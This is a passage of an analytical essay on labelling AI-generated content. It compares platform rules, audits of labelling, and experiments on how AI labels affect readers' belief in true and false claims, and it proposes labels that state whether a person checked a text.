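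If software catches 71% of the errors in a story and an editor catches a third of the rest, together they catch 81%, about as many as the best editor in the original calculation. This assumes that the editor is no worse at finding the errors the software missed than at finding others, and stays just as alert when told that software has already checked the story. If the editor stops looking, the total falls to 71%.

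Rules that count only human review may therefore favour the less accurate of two sites. The EU's labelling rule, for example, can exempt a site whose competent editor checks the facts and misses two-thirds of the errors, but not a site that relies on an excellent automated checker alone. This makes sense if the rule is meant to ensure that a person answers for the text, but it is a problem if the rule is meant to ensure accuracy.

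If the rule let automated checks replace an editor, any publisher could run a cheap program and call it review. To prevent this, regulators would need a standard test that measured both missed errors and false alarms on news stories, and the test should use realistic mistakes. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) used errors from published corrections. These are probably closer to what an editor faces than planted errors are, although they include only mistakes that somebody eventually noticed.

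Publishers could measure their human reviewers in a similar way. An editor who approves 200 items a day could receive four with planted errors, which the system would block from going online. After 20 working days, the newspaper would have 80 results, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is, so a low score would be more informative than a high one.

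## What platforms require to be labelled, and what labels do to readers

If an editor misses two errors in three, those errors reach readers, and on a site with no editor every error does. A label could at least prompt readers to be careful. European law requires some publishers to add one, but people find much of what they read and watch on large platforms, which have their own labelling rules.

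### Most platform rules are about realism

Under YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, creators must disclose when AI made a real person appear to do something they never did, altered footage of a real event or place, or produced a realistic scene that didn't happen. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can require a label on photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not on still images. TikTok's rule covers realistic images too, as Rodrigue (2026) explains in *TikTok AI disclosure policy*.

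In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors banned AI-generated content from new and existing articles, as Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still accept a model's suggestions for refining their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.

| Platform | What triggers the rule | Who must act | Penalty | Does it cover written text? |
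|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic AI content, or AI music as a video's main focus | The creator, though YouTube also adds labels itself | For repeated failures, a label added by YouTube, removal of the content, or suspension from the YouTube Partner Programme | No |
| Meta | Realistic AI video or audio | The person who posts it, though Meta also labels what it detects | Unspecified | No |
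| TikTok | Realistic AI people or scenes | The creator, though TikTok also adds labels itself | Removal, according to ConductAtlas | No |
| Wikipedia | AI origin and, for fast deletion, lack of human review | The editor who adds the text | Other editors undo the edit or delete the page | Yes |

A video can therefore spread unreviewed AI text without a label. Suppose the health site hires a presenter to read its AI-written story about the new tablet over real footage of a pharmacy, and the script gives the number of patients as 420 instead of 240. YouTube treats writing a script with AI as production assistance, so the site doesn't have to disclose it. If a realistic AI voice read the script on Instagram, Meta would require a label, even if a doctor had checked every word.

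The site could also post the story as plain text on Facebook without breaking Meta's labelling rule. Reddit has no platform-wide rule and leaves the decision to individual forums, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. In July 2026 Google added a panel headed "How this ad was made" to its search engine, but the panel is for adverts, not the articles Google ranks.

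TikTok may be moving towards a rule based on how much an account posts. In July it announced that it would test ways to detect accounts posting AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). An account that posts dozens of medical videos a day is much more likely to publish without review than one that uploads a single realistic picture of a tornado. TikTok could also act against such an account without judging how realistic each video looks.

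Wikipedia comes closest to a rule about review. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete obviously machine-written and unchecked pages without the usual week of discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. A separate guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, allows editors to undo a whole series of edits without examining each one if the person who made them has a history of adding AI text. Anyone may restore the text if they first check all of it closely against its sources and take responsibility for it. This leaves the checking to whoever wants to keep the text, which seems fair when a model can write a page in seconds and a volunteer may need an hour to check it.

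### When the person posting says nothing

The video platforms rely heavily on creators' honesty. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, described what can go wrong in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*. In June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. It received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta didn't review it and later said it hadn't needed an AI label.

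The Board decided that Meta should have added its stronger "High Risk AI" label, meant for content that could deceive people on important matters. It also said that Meta relied too much on people disclosing their own use of AI, and asked the company to publish its penalties for failing to disclose it. On its help page, Meta still says only that there may be penalties.

Losing an audience is a more concrete threat. According to the marketing company Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, since 31 August Instagram has required a label on profiles that feature an AI-generated person, and it no longer recommends those without one. But a platform that showed labelled posts to fewer people would give creators a reason to hide their use of AI. YouTube tries to avoid this by promising that disclosure won't limit a video's audience or stop it from earning money.

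European law does little to make platforms responsible for labels. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) points out that the EU's transparency rules focus on creating content rather than sharing it. If a platform in Europe drops a publisher's label, readers can lose the warning without anyone breaking the AI Act's labelling rule. China's labelling measures of September 2025, by contrast, set rules for content-sharing platforms as well as AI providers (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2025).

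### How much the platforms label

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has twice tested whether platforms label undisclosed AI content. In the first test, in October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

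For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what it posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

Many of the marks were lost because companies use different formats, according to IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. OpenAI and Google use a C2PA content credential to record that a file is AI-made, while Meta uses an older kind of photo metadata. LinkedIn read the credentials but not the older metadata, so it recognised everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Instagram seemed to do the reverse. Pinterest read both formats but could handle only the simpler credentials that OpenAI used, so it missed Google's.

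LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore each recognised content from two of the three companies, which fits their score of 67%. This looks like a technical problem, and AI companies could solve much of it by putting both formats in every file, as IPTC recommends. Platforms decide separately whether to show the label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps to lead C2PA, told Indicator that some platforms use the credentials internally without showing users anything.

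The non-profit AI Forensics examined TikTok search results for hashtags such as #health and #history. About a quarter of the top 30 results contained AI imagery, and only around half of these had a label. Accounts that specialise in automated production had posted more than 80% of the AI content. These accounts are much like the health site, but they produce video instead of text.

Neither of Indicator's audits included written posts. A platform would have to rely on watermark detectors to label those, and the detectors work poorly on short passages. YouTube, Meta and TikTok have little reason to try, because their labelling rules don't cover text.

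### Do labels help people spot what is false?

Even perfect labelling would help only if people drew the right conclusions from it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this with 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Everyone saw the same 24 social media posts, 12 making true claims and 12 making false ones. Each set of 12 had six AI-generated pictures and six human-made ones. One group saw no labels. Another saw the words "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. In a third group, a third of the posts were mislabelled, so some AI pictures had no label and some human-made ones had one. Participants then said whether they believed each claim.

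The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that didn't.

| Picture | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Made by AI | Fewer people believed them | Fewer people believed them |
| Made by a person | No clear change | More people believed them |

People correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures slightly more often when the pictures were labelled (84.9% of the time) than when they weren't (82.1%). But across all the posts, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Someone with no leaning towards either answer would get about 58 posts in 100 right with labels, compared with 59 without. That drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, but supporters of labels would have hoped for a clear improvement.

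The researchers conclude that people took the label as a sign that a claim was false, and its absence as a sign that a claim was true, instead of thinking harder about the claim itself. One possible explanation is the implied truth effect, which other researchers had found with warnings on misinformation. When some posts have a warning, people may assume that the rest have passed a check.

People who saw many wrong labels kept relying on labels, and they believed more of the false claims with AI pictures than people who saw correct labels did. This is worrying for a platform like TikTok, which labelled only about a third of Indicator's posts in March, because labelling some AI posts could make the unlabelled ones more convincing.

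The participants were also poor judges of whether the labelling was accurate. Among those who saw only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures, though the question may have prompted that answer. Even so, about three-quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

### Labels on written text

The results for text are less consistent. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi found in an experiment that an AI label lowered trust in news headlines, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Unlike in the picture experiment, belief in unlabelled items did not increase. Li and Yang tested labels on accurate and inaccurate articles and found no significant effect on how accurate or credible people thought the articles were.

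*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) suggests that such disagreements may partly come from studying volunteers who had signed up for surveys. Its own experiment used a sample designed to represent UK adults and showed everyone the same text, with an AI label for only half of them. The label made people rate the text as less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. Labels may also affect how people judge a text more than how much it persuades them. Russell and colleagues cite research showing that labels often fail to make AI text less persuasive.

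If a label lowers belief in true and false claims equally, whether it helps depends on how accurate the text is. Suppose 80% of readers would believe any given claim on the health site without a label and 70% would believe it with one. If 5% of the site's claims are false, then for every 100 claims, the average reader believes 9.5 fewer true ones and 0.5 fewer false ones. As before, assume that believing a false claim does nine times as much harm as believing a true one does good. The label then prevents 4.5 units of harm and loses 9.5 units of benefit. It does more good than harm only if over 10% of the claims are false.

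So an AI label that works this way is useful on a careless site and harmful on a careful one, although both may have to use it. People already tend to be too sceptical. A review of 67 papers, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that people are more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news.

The calculation leaves out other uses of a label. Some readers want to avoid AI text on principle, and others may look up the source when they see a label. But the calculation suggests that publishers and platforms should check which claims people have stopped believing before counting lower belief as a success.

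Other labels warn about a post's possible harm, such as misleading readers, instead of disclosing that it came from AI. In an experiment summarised in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that only disclosed AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the posts. Warnings about harm, with or without a mention of AI, were better suited to discouraging sharing.

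Somebody, or some software, has to judge a post before it can carry a warning about harm. Meta could have added its "High Risk AI" label to the Haifa video after the first user reported it, but the page had already published the video by then. A label saying that AI wrote a text can be ready before publication, because nobody has to read the text first.

### What the EU icon tells a reader

The European Commission offers a free icon that publishers can use to meet the EU's labelling rule. It consists mainly of the capital letters "AI". One version adds "GENERATED", another adds "MODIFIED" and a third adds nothing. On an article, the icon can go above the text or near the headline. Publishers may design their own label instead, as long as readers can recognise it just as easily.

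Bontcheva and colleagues describe the user testing in an annex to the code of practice. People in several EU countries saw a range of label designs, and the tests covered noticeability, clarity, authenticity and trust. All the designs were easy to notice, but those with a word such as "modified" were significantly easier to notice and understand. The annex gives no sample sizes or scores, though the full findings and methods are due to be published.

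These tests support adding a word to the letters. There is no sign that the testers also asked whether people could tell if anyone had checked the text, although in European law the need for a label on AI text can depend on whether someone did.

PPC Land describes the "Fully AI-Generated" icon as one for content made without human editorial control. A media lawyer who knew about the exemption for reviewed text and saw this icon at the top of a story about a blood-pressure tablet could reasonably guess that no competent editor had checked the facts.

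Even the lawyer could wrongly conclude that a labelled article was not reviewed, because a cautious newspaper may choose to label an article that its editors have checked. Deep fakes, which are AI-made pictures, recordings or videos that could pass for real, need a label whether or not an editor has approved them, so the icon doesn't show whether an editor reviewed them. Few readers will know what the icon means in each case.

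Readers may not make the code's distinction between a text's artificial origin and its trustworthiness. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, participants treated a label very similar to the EU icon as evidence about whether the claim was true. The label read "AI-Generated" and appeared in the top right corner of the picture, where the code suggests placing the icon. The experiment used pictures, so the effect on articles could differ, but some readers will probably take the icon as a judgment of quality.

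More detail might reduce the confusion. The human rights group WITNESS, quoted by RMIT, argues that a useful label needs a record of where content came from and "what has been done to it". The code encourages publishers to add a second layer of information that opens when a reader clicks the icon. A publisher could use this layer to name the editor who checked the article, or to say that nobody checked it. But only readers who clicked would see this, and those who are already careful are probably the most likely to click.

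### A label that says nobody checked

*More Human or More AI?* (2026) reports that people take "AI-generated" to mean that no human had any input. They would therefore misjudge an article that AI had drafted and a medical journalist had spent an hour checking. Readers also want to know that AI was involved even when a person has reviewed the text, but the EU's exemption allows publishers to leave this out. One short label can't convey both who wrote the text and who checked it.

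ConductAtlas already uses a label that does both. Its summaries of companies' rules appear under the line "Generated by a model from the captured document; not read by a person". The table above relies on one of these summaries for TikTok's penalty, which is that TikTok can remove content that lacks a required label. A reader who takes the warning seriously can check the summary against the excerpt from TikTok's guidelines that ConductAtlas reproduces below it. The excerpt requires labels and bans AI content that misleads people about matters of public importance, but it doesn't mention a penalty for leaving the label off. The penalty may well appear elsewhere in TikTok's guidelines.

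The label is useful there because the evidence is on the same page. A reader who saw the same label on the health site would have to find and understand the trial report. Most people would either ignore the label or distrust the whole story, including the parts that were right.

No published experiment seems to have tested a label stating that nobody reviewed a text. The closest is *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), which tested some labels that mention human review. One short label stated that an article "was largely generated with the help of an AI tool". A longer version described what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article before publication, and gave an address for reporting errors. Another long label, for articles with less AI involvement, stated that a journalist had reviewed, edited and approved everything.

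This design can't isolate the effect of mentioning review, because the long labels differed from the short ones in several other ways. Readers were also never told that review was missing. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that detailed disclosures like these, covering AI use, human oversight and accountability, made readers more likely to check sources but less likely to trust the article or subscribe, even though they said they preferred more detail.

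If readers trust a site less after learning that an editor checked its AI text, they may well trust it even less after learning that nobody did. In surveys that Russell and colleagues cite, 19% of people were comfortable reading AI-generated news, compared with 30% for news made by people and AI together. Lower trust could be the right reaction to a careless site, but it also gives the owner a reason to leave the label off, because a site that discloses it has no editor is likely to lose readers to a similar site that doesn't disclose this.

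A label for reviewed content creates the opposite problem. AlgoSoc, a research group that contributed to the work on the EU's code, proposed a quality label showing how a publisher had used AI and what safeguards it had, but wanted user testing first. Such a label could benefit publishers who pay for real editing, but Brown Brothers Media would presumably have been willing to use it too.

The same researchers warn that people may assume a text without an AI label is human-written. A "not reviewed" label could similarly make people think that somebody had reviewed every unlabelled article. This would be a serious mistake on today's internet, where many careless sites would never use the label.

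The wording also needs to suit the material. If a flood warning is labelled as unreviewed by a person, some people might wait for confirmation when they should leave their homes. "Published automatically from river gauges run by the national weather service" would be just as honest and would show what the warning was based on. The tablet story might be labelled "Written by AI from a drug company's press release; nobody has checked it against the trial", so that readers know its weakness and where to look.

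Researchers could test these options with a fairly simple experiment. They could show people the same health story, containing both true and false claims, with no notice or with one of four: "AI-generated", "not checked by a person", both together, or "AI-generated and checked by an editor". They would ask readers what they thought had happened before publication and which claims they believed, and record how many opened the trial report. Placing an unlabelled article beside the story would show whether the notice made other text seem more reliable. The new label would be worth using if it lowered belief in the false claims more than in the true ones, or if it led more readers to open the report without making them dismiss everything else.

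If the label worked, publishing software could add it to any story that had no recorded approval from an editor. An honest publisher would then not have to remember to add it, and someone at the site would have to choose to remove it from a story.
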